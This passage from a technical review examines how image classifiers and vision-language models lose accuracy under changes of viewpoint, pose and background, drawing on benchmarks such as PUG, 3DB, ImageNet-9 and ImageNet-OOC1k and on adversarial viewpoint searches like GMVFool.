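Household clutter can't explain the fall from 79% to 33%, because the drone photographed objects in front of green screens and the team cropped the pictures to the object. To separate the effect of the angle from that of the wobble, Leung and colleagues started with pictures from each class's easiest view, using only those a network had recognised. The network was still right 80% to 90% of the time when they swapped in another picture from the same stop, but with a picture from the worst angle, accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower than for the easiest view. The angle therefore mattered much more than the wobble. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because they used the networks' own results to choose the easiest view, and each class has only 20 objects, however many pictures there are.

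The training results also suggest that photographs of a few hundred objects can partly fill gaps in ImageNet. On 13 classes of ALOI, which none of the networks had trained on, those trained further on OOWL500 scored 71%, against 55% for those trained further on ImageNet. In another experiment, Leung and colleagues used 11,040 training images each time and compared 16 objects per class seen from one angle with two objects per class seen from all eight. For more than half of the classes, accuracy was at least as high with two objects. The test images came from OOWL500 itself, where all eight angles are equally common, so using more angles and fewer objects may help less with ordinary photographs.

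### How PUG turns 3D models into a test

Rendering avoids the imprecision of staged photographs and the need to own the objects. *PUG* (2023), a project from Meta and academic partners, uses Unreal Engine, software that many video games run on. The team starts with assets, ready-made 3D objects and surroundings from online stores. They load them into the engine, define which properties can change and package the result as a program. A researcher then writes a scene specification, a short text file that lists the object, background, size, texture, light and angles. A Python library sends this file to the program, which arranges the scene, freezes it and returns an image. Rendering a 512 by 512 pixel image takes about a second on a single graphics processor.

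PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations:

70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040 images

If a network recognises an elephant on a road but misses the same elephant in a museum, the change of surroundings caused the error. *PUG* trained a ResNet-50 on 50 of its 64 backgrounds, and the network recognised 80% of the animals on the other 14. When a network was trained on only 30 backgrounds, its accuracy on the remaining 34 was much lower. Both networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly.

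When the team let a few animals appear on every background during training, accuracy for the other animals on the held-out backgrounds went down. This contradicts the usual expectation that familiar values in new combinations are easier than new values. The held-out backgrounds then appeared in training only with the few chosen animals, so the network probably learned to treat those backgrounds as a cue for those animals. With textures, however, showing at least ten animals in every texture helped the network with the rest.

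The matched scenes also let the team examine a model's internal representation, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that it computes for each image. They took the embedding of a penguin in one place, subtracted that of the same penguin in another place, and did the same for other animals. If v and w are two such differences, their cosine similarity is

sim(v, w) = v · w / (|v| |w|)

The similarity score is 1 if two shifts in the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Across nine vision-language models, the average was 0.78 for changes of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. A new background therefore shifted the embeddings of different animals in similar directions. That might make it easier to separate the background from the animal, but the models' answers could still depend on the background.

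### What PUG found about trained classifiers

PUG: ImageNet tests classifiers that already know ImageNet's labels. It has 724 objects from 151 classes and changes one factor at a time. Here are the accuracies, in percent, for five of the 11 models in the comparison. "Turned" means that the object rotates about its upright axis, and "tipped" that it rolls onto its side:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Turned | Tipped | Size | Light | Background |
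|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 84.3 | 38.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 4.1 | 26.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

The 81.5% figure comes from photographs and the 38.0% figure from renderings of other objects, so the fall includes any difficulty the network has with rendered images in general and doesn't measure the effect of turning an object alone. The columns also don't rank the factors by importance. Light has the lowest scores, but the team chose the range of brightness, and a wide enough range would make any factor look harmful.

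Comparisons within the rendered images are safer. All 11 models did worse on tipped objects than on turned ones. This is consistent with photographs mostly showing things upright, provided the two sets of rotations covered similar angles. Swin beat the ViT-Base model on every factor, although its accuracy on ImageNet photographs was slightly lower. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 13 points lower than ViT-Large on the photographs but nearly equalled it on turned objects. It scored a little lower than ViT-Large on light and background.

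Training on more captioned images made little difference. Two versions of a smaller CLIP model, one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2 billion, differed by at most 2.4 points on any factor.

*PUG* found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and robustness across the 11 models, but Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ObjectNet closely followed accuracy on ImageNet. The two findings need not conflict. With 11 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.6 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The *PUG* comparison also mixes CLIP with models trained on ImageNet labels, while Taori and colleagues fitted their line to models trained on ImageNet alone.

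The team built PUG: SPAR, another of the sets, to find the step at which a vision-language model fails. The scenes start with an empty background, then add one animal, then a second. Most models could identify the background. But when choosing between a "left" and a "right" caption for a single animal, ten models scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, about as well as guessing. An ordinary photograph with a long caption would not have shown whether the model had missed the animal or only its position. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

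### How 3DB searches for failures

PUG supplies ready-made test sets, while *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for investigating a particular model. The user provides 3D objects and surroundings and chooses what may vary, such as rotation, zoom or texture. The program picks combinations of these settings according to a search rule, renders them with the free software Blender and gives the images to the model. It then shows which combinations caused errors.

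Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, on rendered scenes using one 3D object for each of 16 classes. They first placed the objects on 20 backgrounds. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard, and the orange and the lemon depended on the background much more than the tennis ball did. The surroundings also light the object in these scenes, so moving the orange from the pier to the factory yard changes its shading as well as its background.

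They then rendered a coffee mug in 408 places. The network did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst in rooms and cities, even though mugs are usually indoors. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so visual clutter seems to have mattered more than whether the place suited a mug.

The tool can also vary two factors together. Zooming in by a factor of two generally helped the network recognise the orange, but in one sunlit mountain scene it made the network fail.

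In another experiment, Leclerc and colleagues covered eight objects with seven kinds of animal skin. Among images the network had originally classified correctly, accuracy fell by 90–95%, and the answers usually matched the skin better than the shape. The pitcher was an exception, as the network most often labelled it "vase".

The network did worse on the mug when its inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they tested whether the contents mattered by filling the virtual mug with mixtures of coffee, milk and water. From a fixed viewpoint, the network gave the same answer for every mixture in only 20.7% of cases. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while more water or milk led to answers such as "bucket" and "pill bottle". One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

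### Do rendered failures happen in real rooms?

Leclerc and colleagues checked some of their results with physical objects. They had 3D models of a studio room and several objects in it. For each object, they chose five renderings that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt each scene in the room, using a phone app to help match the positions of the object and camera. ResNet-18 was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both 85% of the time.

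Half of the chosen renderings were failures, so the results on renderings and photographs would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, whatever the network's accuracy on the photographs. The actual agreement of 85% is well above that, so most of the failures were more than flaws in the rendering. Agreement was higher for the bowl, mug and sandal than for metal objects such as the hammer and drill, perhaps because reflections are hard to imitate. But each object had only ten scenes, so one changed answer moves its score by 10 percentage points. The check also covered only one network and one room, and Leclerc and colleagues had adjusted the objects' surfaces by hand to look more realistic.

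However, ResNet-18 recognised the rendered bowl 17.5% of the time on a plain white background and in an easy pose, against 84% for ImageNet photographs of bowls. The figures were 13.4% and 42% for the mug, and 100% and 76% for the lemon. These differences may come from the rendering or from the single bowl, mug and lemon that Leclerc and colleagues used. Either way, the experiment with 408 backgrounds used a mug that the network seldom recognised even on white.

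Leung and colleagues found a larger mismatch when they trained models on simple renderings from ModelNet, a collection of 3D shapes. Adding these renderings to ImageNet images lowered accuracy on the drone photographs, even though the renderings showed the objects from many angles. Adding drone photographs from one angle raised accuracy by at least 20 points. ModelNet renderings are much plainer than those of PUG, so the result applies more to crude renderings than to current ones.

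Rendered scenes are therefore most useful for finding out why a particular error occurs, and photographs for confirming that it also occurs with real objects. ObjectNet measures the total loss of accuracy in people's homes more realistically, but shows its causes less clearly. Neither kind of test shows how often a user would see the failures. ObjectNet's instructions called for rotations from all directions, and many of the rendered tests also choose poses at random, so upside-down mugs are far more common in these tests than in most kitchens. Converting the scores into an expected error rate would require weighting each pose by how often it occurs where the system will be used.

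## How much does recognition depend on the background?

Changing the background in a rendered scene or staged photograph can also change the lighting on the object. Cut-and-paste composites leave the object's pixels almost unchanged, so they come closer to isolating the background's effect.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 and the background gap. The team merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Software cut out the objects, and the team removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

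The test images come in several variants. Only-FG shows the object on a black background. Mixed-Same places it on a background from another image of the same class, and Mixed-Rand uses a background from a randomly chosen class. For example, a fish usually still appears in water in Mixed-Same, but may appear on a lawn from a dog image in Mixed-Rand.

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets have rough edges and traces of the old background, so the effect of these flaws should largely cancel out. Here are the accuracies of two ResNet-50 networks, in percent:

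| Training images | Untouched | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |

For the first network, the gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. The second network loses 19.9 points between the untouched photographs and Mixed-Rand, but it loses about 14 of them when the object moves to another background of its own class, so most of its drop has little to do with a mismatch. If Xiao and colleagues had compared Mixed-Rand with the untouched photographs, the two networks would have looked almost equally dependent on the background, because the first network's drop is 20.7 points.

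Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduces the gap. Training with finer labels reduced it by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it.

A misleading background also lowered accuracy more than having no background. The first network scored 84.1% on Only-FG, 8.5 points more than on Mixed-Rand, even though objects on a black background must have been rare in its training images.

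To test backgrounds alone, the team covered each object's bounding box with strips copied from its surroundings. The first network named the right class for 43.6% of these images and the second for 17.8%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Another network, trained only on images with the objects covered, classified 49.1% of the untouched photographs correctly.

Only part of this accuracy comes from the background. A network trained on objects against black, which could not learn about backgrounds, still scored 22.6% on the covered images. The shape of the covered rectangle probably revealed the object's size.

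Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. One background taken from an insect picture caused this error for 52% of the non-insect objects, though most insect backgrounds did so much less often. Because the search picked the worst background for each object, the 87.5% figure is a poor guide to the error rate with an ordinary background.

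### How ImageNet-OOC1k grades a mismatch

In ImageNet-9, a dog in a fox's field and a dog on a coral reef both count as mismatches. ImageNet-OOC1k, the set of composite images by Bersch and colleagues, grades such mismatches by degree.

The team cut out the objects using existing masks, which mark each object's pixels. An inpainting model filled the holes with plausible scenery. Automatic filling often left repeated textures or remains of the object, so a person chose the region to remove, repeated the step where necessary and kept only the backgrounds that looked right. The team pasted cut-outs from 918 classes at random positions. The main experiment uses 953,862 composites and 260 of the 1,137 backgrounds.

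The distance between two classes comes from the last layer of a classifier. This layer holds a list of weights for each class, and it multiplies the features of an image by these weights to get the class's score. Classes with similar weights depend on similar features. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the weight lists of classes i and j, the distance is

D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity that *PUG* used for embeddings, so D is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and 1 for lists at right angles. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten ImageNet classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. The nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "coral reef" are sea creatures. For each background, the team ranked the pasted objects by their distance from the class of the background's original object.

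Most of the 35 models are transformers or convolutional networks trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, and one is a CLIP model. None is a vision-language model that answers in sentences.

### What happened as the distance grew

Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 farthest, with an average fall of 14.5 points across the models. CLIP followed the same trend. Adjusting for position, size and the general difficulty of each background and cut-out reduced the average fall to 9.9 points. Most of that reduction came from the cut-outs, since some objects are hard to recognise on any background.

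When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 3% by chance. This shows that the networks have learned a good deal about backgrounds, but it isn't evidence of a fault. An ImageNet classifier must choose a class even though it has no label for an empty scene, and "shark" is a sensible choice for open water.

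The steady decline is an average over backgrounds. Accuracy tended to fall with distance on 184 of the 260 backgrounds and to rise on the other 76, including 25 where the rise was strong (a rank correlation above 0.5). Rises were more common in man-made places than in natural scenes, where accuracy mostly fell. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a room or a street may suit a wider range of objects than a forest does, but they have not tested this. Some of the rises may instead come from the objects. For example, if a background once held a television, its nearest classes probably include monitors and screens, which are easy to confuse on any background.

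The effect also depends strongly on the object. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) tested eight kinds of object on eight kinds of background. Moving airplane cut-outs from plain grey to buildings lowered recognition by 51 points, but moving them to clouds lowered it by only 4. For dogs, no background lowered it by more than about 2 points.

Li used 20 classifiers to choose the pairing of objects with backgrounds that was hardest overall, then tested it with new photographs on 14 other classifiers. The test included only classifiers whose number of correct answers hardly changed when each object was pasted back onto its own surroundings. They averaged 50.3% correct on random pairings and 43.7% on the hard one. Different classifiers therefore share this weakness, but airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for most of the 6.6-point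 difference.

### Does the decline depend on the definition of distance?

According to Bersch and colleagues, recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object. They checked this by keeping the composites and the models' answers fixed and changing only the measure that puts them in order:

| Measure of distance | Average accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
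| Weights of ten ImageNet classifiers | Falls by 14.5 points |
| Weights of a new classifier layer on each of three other networks | Falls by 8.1 to 12.5 points |
| Similarity between example pictures of the classes | Falls, then rises to about 2 points above the start |
| CLIP embeddings of the class names | Falls, then rises above the start |
| Steps between the class names in WordNet | Falls, then rises |

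WordNet is a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, where "hen" is a few steps from "rooster" but many from "holster". By this measure, the backgrounds farthest from the object are not the hardest. The steady decline appears only when the distance comes from a layer trained to tell ImageNet's classes apart. The picture-similarity measure is especially clear evidence of this because it uses features from DINOv2, one of the three networks in the second row.

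A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that the object and the background each contribute features and that the classifier adds them up. Suppose also that all weight lists have length 1 and that the background's features point along the weights of its own class, b, with strength k. The background then adds

k (uₒ · u_b) = k [1 − D(o, b)]

to the score of the object's class, o. It adds k to the score of class b, however far apart the two classes are. A greater distance therefore means less support for the right answer and undiminished support for a wrong one. In this model some decline follows from the definition of distance, though the definition cannot say how many answers will change.

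The team checked for circular reasoning by testing models whose weights had not been used to calculate the distance. Their accuracy fell by about as much, dropping 13.3 points for unrelated families and 17.2 for close relatives, compared with 15.4 for the models whose weights had been used. The decline therefore can't be explained simply by testing each model against its own weights. But different networks can learn similar relations between classes from the same labels, and the three replacement layers also learned from ImageNet labels. The results therefore support a steady decline along a scale that reflects how classifiers separate ImageNet's classes. Nobody has compared this scale with human judgements, so it is unknown whether accuracy also declines as a pairing looks stranger to people.

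### Finding the object and still giving the wrong answer

A network can fail on a composite because it doesn't detect the object, or because it detects the object but gives more weight to something else. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Another list, the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the network classifies the image from this token alone. The team also applied the final classifier layer to every patch to see which class it would assign to each.

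Bersch and colleagues called an error "found-but-lost" if at least 20 patches pointed to the object's class but the final answer was wrong. These errors occurred in 14.1% of 75,000 composites and made up about a third of all errors. The right class was among the network's top five guesses in 98.7% of these cases, and was typically second. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the object's class while the CLS token moved away from it. The researchers call this an aggregation failure, meaning the network did not combine the patches' evidence properly.

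The patches are less independent than this may suggest. When the network was clearly right, an average of about 142 of the 196 patches pointed to the object's class, but the cut-outs cover only about a tenth of the picture, or some 20 patches. Most of the 142 patches therefore show background and must have received the information from elsewhere in the network. The other two thirds of the errors, in which few or no patches pointed to the object, account for most of the fall in accuracy with distance. Aggregation failure is therefore a real pattern among the errors but not the main reason for the decline.

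To see whether the lost answers were recoverable, the team swapped the network's first and second choices under three conditions. The two scores had to be close, the two classes had to be far apart, and the patches for the second choice had to form a tighter cluster than those for the first. This corrected 4,705 errors and spoiled 456 right answers:

(4,705 − 456) / 75,000 = 5.7 percentage points

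The measured gain is probably too high, because the team chose the thresholds on the same 75,000 images used to measure it. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. For the smallest transformer, the rule made more right answers wrong than it recovered answers the model had found and then lost. All of the images were composites, so the gain on ordinary photographs could be even smaller.

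Swapping two answers after the last layer can correct a particular error but may leave its cause in place, because the background has already influenced the earlier layers. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) compares pairs of images with and without a cue, including backgrounds from Waterbirds. At successive layers, Wang and Lu replaced the network's activations at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue. This largely undid the cue's effect on the answer in early layers but not in later ones, where the difference between the two images had already spread to other locations.

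### Detectors and models that answer in text

An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a written description and draws a box around whatever fits. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, tested two of them, GLIP-T and FIBER-B, on 10,578 images. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto generated backgrounds, mainly skies, landscapes and seasonal scenes, making three new versions of each image. They also retrained both detectors on objects repeated across different backgrounds. The scores are average precision, which for detectors also requires the box to be in the right place:

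| Detector | Original images | Originals plus replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| GLIP-T | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| GLIP-T, retrained | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| FIBER-B | 22.7 | 20.1 |
| FIBER-B, retrained | 37.6 | 33.1 |

The losses of 2.3 and 2.6 points for the two original detectors are somewhat too small, because a quarter of the images in the second column are the originals. If one could simply average this score over images, the images with replaced backgrounds alone would score about 16.0 and 19.2, which are losses of 3.1 and 3.5 points. However, some of the loss may come from pasting, because the test has no counterpart to Mixed-Same. A description that mentions the surroundings, such as "a man beside a river", may also no longer be true once the background is replaced.

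Li and colleagues describe their retrained detectors as stable when the background changes. That description fits GLIP-T, which lost only 0.4 points. The retrained FIBER-B lost 4.5 points, more than it did before retraining, and its relative drop stayed at about 12%. It is still much more accurate than GLIP-T on both sets of images, but it is less stable when the background changes.

For vision-language models that answer in text, the background sometimes helps recognition and sometimes hurts it. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA named 71% of objects correctly with the background masked and 62% in the full scene, while InternVL did better with the background present. The effect may depend as much on how visible the object is as on the model. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that removing the background helped when the object was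 clear, but that models could use hints from the background when the object was hidden.

### Is it a mistake to use the background?

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against dismissing every link between objects and backgrounds as a spurious correlation. One of their examples is a photograph of a particular dog, which is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture. In another, a car is so hard to make out on its own that CLIP labels the cropped image "plug", but it gives the label "car" when shown the whole scene. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) describes how people similarly use other objects and the general scene to identify a partly hidden object.

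Relying on the background can also cause errors. CLIP misidentified an apple as a tennis ball in one full image but recognised it in the crop. A model could also mistake a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa for a snow leopard.

Probability theory gives a way to tell the cases apart. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that, for each animal, its visible features don't depend on where it stands. Then

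odds of cow = [P(features | cow) / P(features | camel)] × [P / P]

In the earlier example, 5% of the cows and 95% of the camels stood on sand, so sand multiplies the odds of a cow by 1/19. If a half-hidden animal looks ten times more like a cow than a camel, the odds of a cow are 10/19, a probability of 34%. "Camel" is then the better guess, as long as the new pictures come from the same source. In a place where both animals stand on sand equally often, sand multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability that the same animal is a cow is 91%. Applying the old factor of 1/19 there would still favour "camel", which is probably wrong.

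A model can give the background the correct weight and still be unacceptable to some users. If it labels every half-hidden animal on sand a camel, it makes the fewest errors overall in the original conditions, but it gets every half-hidden cow on sand wrong. If those errors are serious, worst-group accuracy matters more than average accuracy, and the model should give the background less weight.

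A clearly visible object should also be recognisable with almost no help from its background. If the object's features favour an apple by 10,000 to 1, a tennis court behind it should make no difference. People can recognise most of the objects in ImageNet, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that their networks relied on backgrounds more than people do. The large drops in accuracy on clearly visible objects are therefore better evidence that the networks rely too much on backgrounds than their accuracy on backgrounds alone.

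Janouskova and colleagues try to keep the benefit of context without the harm. Their method uses a detector to propose crops, then classifies the best crop and the full image separately. It weights the confidence of each answer by how likely the region is to contain an object, and takes the answer with the higher score. They report improvements on both familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. The method still depends on the confidence scores, though, so a very confident wrong answer of "tennis ball" would override a less confident correct answer of "apple".

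Ignoring the background may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. In ImageNet-9, a network trained on untouched images scored 86.0% on untouched test images, while one trained on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds carry no information about the class, scored 73.2%. Nearly all of this loss comes from training on pasted images, since a network trained on Mixed-Same, which also uses pasted images but has informative backgrounds, scored only 75.0%. The missing context accounts for about 2 points, while accuracy on randomly chosen backgrounds rose from 51.4% to 71.5%. Context had little to add because the classes were nine broad ones and the objects were mostly visible. It would probably help more with small, blurred or half-hidden objects.

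## How much does recognition depend on the viewpoint?

An object can be hard to recognise from some angles even when the background is removed. In the drone photographs by Leung and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply at some angles although green screens hid the room. The size of the measured loss depends on whether a test averages over many viewpoints or searches for those that reduce accuracy most.

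### Average accuracy in unusual poses

In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rendered familiar objects in unusual poses and found that two standard networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, misclassified most of the images. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), Abbas and Deny ran a similar test on 38 newer networks. They rotated 17 virtual objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, around one axis at a time. Each object appeared on two backgrounds that suited it and on plain grey. They used only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright, so a general difficulty with rendered images is unlikely to explain the failures.

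Accuracy was 29.5 points lower on average in the unusual poses than in nearly upright ones, with losses ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. The type of network and the training objective made little difference, but the amount of training data mattered. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images, had the smallest loss. SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did no better than EfficientNet. Abbas and Deny point out that EfficientNet's training also rotated and sheared its images, while SWAG's only cropped and flipped them.

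Accuracy was lowest when the object was turned 90 degrees from upright. Most networks did slightly worse on turns in depth, which reveal a different side of the object, than on turns within the image plane. EfficientNet did very well when the whole picture was rotated, which its training had included, but less well when only the object was turned.

When an object lay on its side, the weaker networks did better if the scenery stayed upright, while the best networks did better if the scenery turned with the object. The best networks also improved when Abbas and Deny replaced the natural backgrounds with grey. The weaker networks apparently got hints from upright scenery, whereas the mismatch between object and scenery seems to have hurt the best networks.

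Abbas and Deny then changed the size of the objects as well as turning them about all three axes. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(right when turned and resized) = P(right when turned) × P(right when resized)

A network that recognises 80% of turned objects and 70% of resized ones should recognise 56% of objects with both changes (0.8 × 0.7). Subtracting the separate losses of 20 and 30 points from 100% would give 50%, so the two changes together do slightly less harm than the sum of their separate effects. The best network scored only 75% on objects with both changes.

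Losses were much smaller on CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday objects. Across ten classes, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, though four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on CO3D. Average accuracy depends heavily on which viewpoints a test includes, and CO3D has few of the views that caused errors in the rendered test because the filmed objects were mostly in their usual poses.

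### People and models on the same images

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models the same test. They took one 3D model from each of 51 ImageNet classes and rendered it without a background, upright and in 180 random rotations. For each object they picked one rotated view that EfficientNet had recognised and one that it had got wrong, except for six objects that it had recognised in every rotation. The test therefore had 147 images, made up of 51 upright views, 51 rotated views that EfficientNet got right and 45 that it got wrong.

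For each image, the person or model chose between two names. The wrong name was EfficientNet's own mistake or, where it had been right, usually its second choice. The 24 participants saw each picture for a limited time, 12 of them for 40 milliseconds and the other 12 for 150. A flickering pattern of coloured squares then replaced the picture, and the two names appeared. Afterwards, participants saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The scores are in percent:

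| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
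| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Random guessing gives 50% on this test, so the scores on rotated images overstate how often the networks recognise the object. A network that recognised the object in 40% of the images and chose at random on the rest would score 70%, about the same as SWAG. Claude 3 Opus could fall below 50% because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong.

The artificial look of the images had little to do with the five networks' failures, since they scored between 91.1% and 100% when Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by only 10 degrees.

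How the team selected the images is a more serious concern. Vision networks tend to make similar mistakes, so including views that fooled EfficientNet puts other networks at a disadvantage. When the team checked this by separating out the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, the five networks averaged 80.0% on these and 54.2% on the others. People scored nearly 100% on the easier set too, so they were still well ahead.

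This check may favour the networks, since it keeps only poses that one network has already recognised. A fairer figure would weight the two sets by how often they occur. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, based on the earlier work by Abbas and Deny. With that weight, the five networks would score

0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 = 76.3%

This is only a rough estimate, because the 14.5% comes from other objects. It still leaves the networks more than 20 points behind people. There may be another bias, because the wrong names came from EfficientNet's guesses and similar networks were probably prone to choosing them. Neither the check nor the reweighting removes this bias.

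Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 1.2 points below people with unlimited time, which is within the margin of error because the standard error of Gemini's score, with about 96 rotated images, is about 1.5 points. The reason for its success is unknown. Its training data may have included these objects, since the 3D models were available online, or it may have contained more objects in odd positions. The wording of the question also affects scores. On the images that had fooled EfficientNet, a small change in wording lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

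These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the table provides little information about current ones. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described the effects of position, size, orientation and context on large vision-language models as largely unexplored, and proposed a benchmark to measure them.

### Does a brief glance make people see like networks?

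People who saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds scored 69.8%, close to the networks' 67.1%. They did much better with 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the extra time to gather more evidence or send signals back to earlier visual areas, which the flickering pattern would interrupt. The five networks process each image in a single pass and can't take longer over a hard one.

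The further improvement to 98.9% without a time limit is harder to interpret, because participants had already seen the pictures once and this time saw the two names from the start. Someone choosing between "stretcher" and "matchstick" can look for wheels or a match head while the picture is still visible.

Similar scores need not mean similar mistakes. To compare mistakes, the team measured error consistency, which is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, corrected for chance. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is

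c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With an observed agreement of c_obs, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would be expected to agree on 58% of the images by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. The networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with the people who had 40 milliseconds.

The stretcher is one of the images that most people got right and all five networks got wrong. Ollikka and colleagues speculate that the networks mistook its thin legs for matches, while people relied on the overall shape. The result was the opposite for a jellyfish, which people often mistook for a lampshade, perhaps because they had no time to see the pattern on its body. These explanations rest on a few striking images, and testing them would require changing an object's surface and shape separately.

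### How a program finds harmful viewpoints

All of these tests use viewpoints or poses chosen by hand or at random. The ViewFool method (Dong and colleagues, 2022) instead searches for viewpoints that make a particular classifier fail. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster version called GMVFool.

Both methods start with photographs of an object from many sides and build a neural radiance field (NeRF) from them. A NeRF is a learned model of how the object looks in three dimensions. For any point in space and any viewing direction, it gives a colour c and a density τ, which is near zero in empty air and high in solid matter. To calculate one pixel, the program samples points along a line from the camera through that pixel and adds up their colours:

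pixel colour = Σ Tₘ (1 − e^(−τₘδₘ)) cₘ

Here δₘ is the distance to the next sample and Tₘ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point m. The factor in brackets is close to 1 for solid matter and 0 for air, so a solid surface contributes its own colour and hides whatever is behind it. Training adjusts the NeRF until its images match the photographs. It can then render the object from new viewpoints.

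A viewpoint v has six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. GMVFool looks for a whole distribution p(v) of harmful viewpoints, because a single one might work only through a flaw in the NeRF. It maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p)

where R(v) is the rendered image, f the classifier, y the correct label and L the classification loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p. The entropy H(p) is larger when the distribution is more spread out, so this term keeps the search from settling on one camera position. Ruan and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.01.

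At each step, GMVFool draws 100 viewpoints, renders the object from each and runs the classifier on the images. It then shifts the distribution towards the viewpoints with the highest losses. The search needs only the classifier's outputs. A limit on each of the six numbers keeps the camera within a chosen range.

The main difference between the two methods is the form of the distribution. ViewFool uses one bell-shaped Gaussian, so it tends to find a single cluster of harmful views. GMVFool uses a weighted sum of K Gaussians:

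p(u) = Σ ωₖ N(μₖ, σₖ²)

The variable u is a rescaled version of v, and each Gaussian has its own weight ωₖ, centre μₖ and width σₖ. If a sofa is hard to recognise both from behind and from steeply above, different Gaussians can cover the two regions. GMVFool also uses a faster kind of NeRF, and a search takes about 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool.

### High averages and low worst cases

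A classifier can be right from almost everywhere and still fail completely in a worst-case search. Suppose it recognises a kettle from every direction except those within 20 degrees of straight below. These make up

(1 − cos 20°) / 2 = 3%

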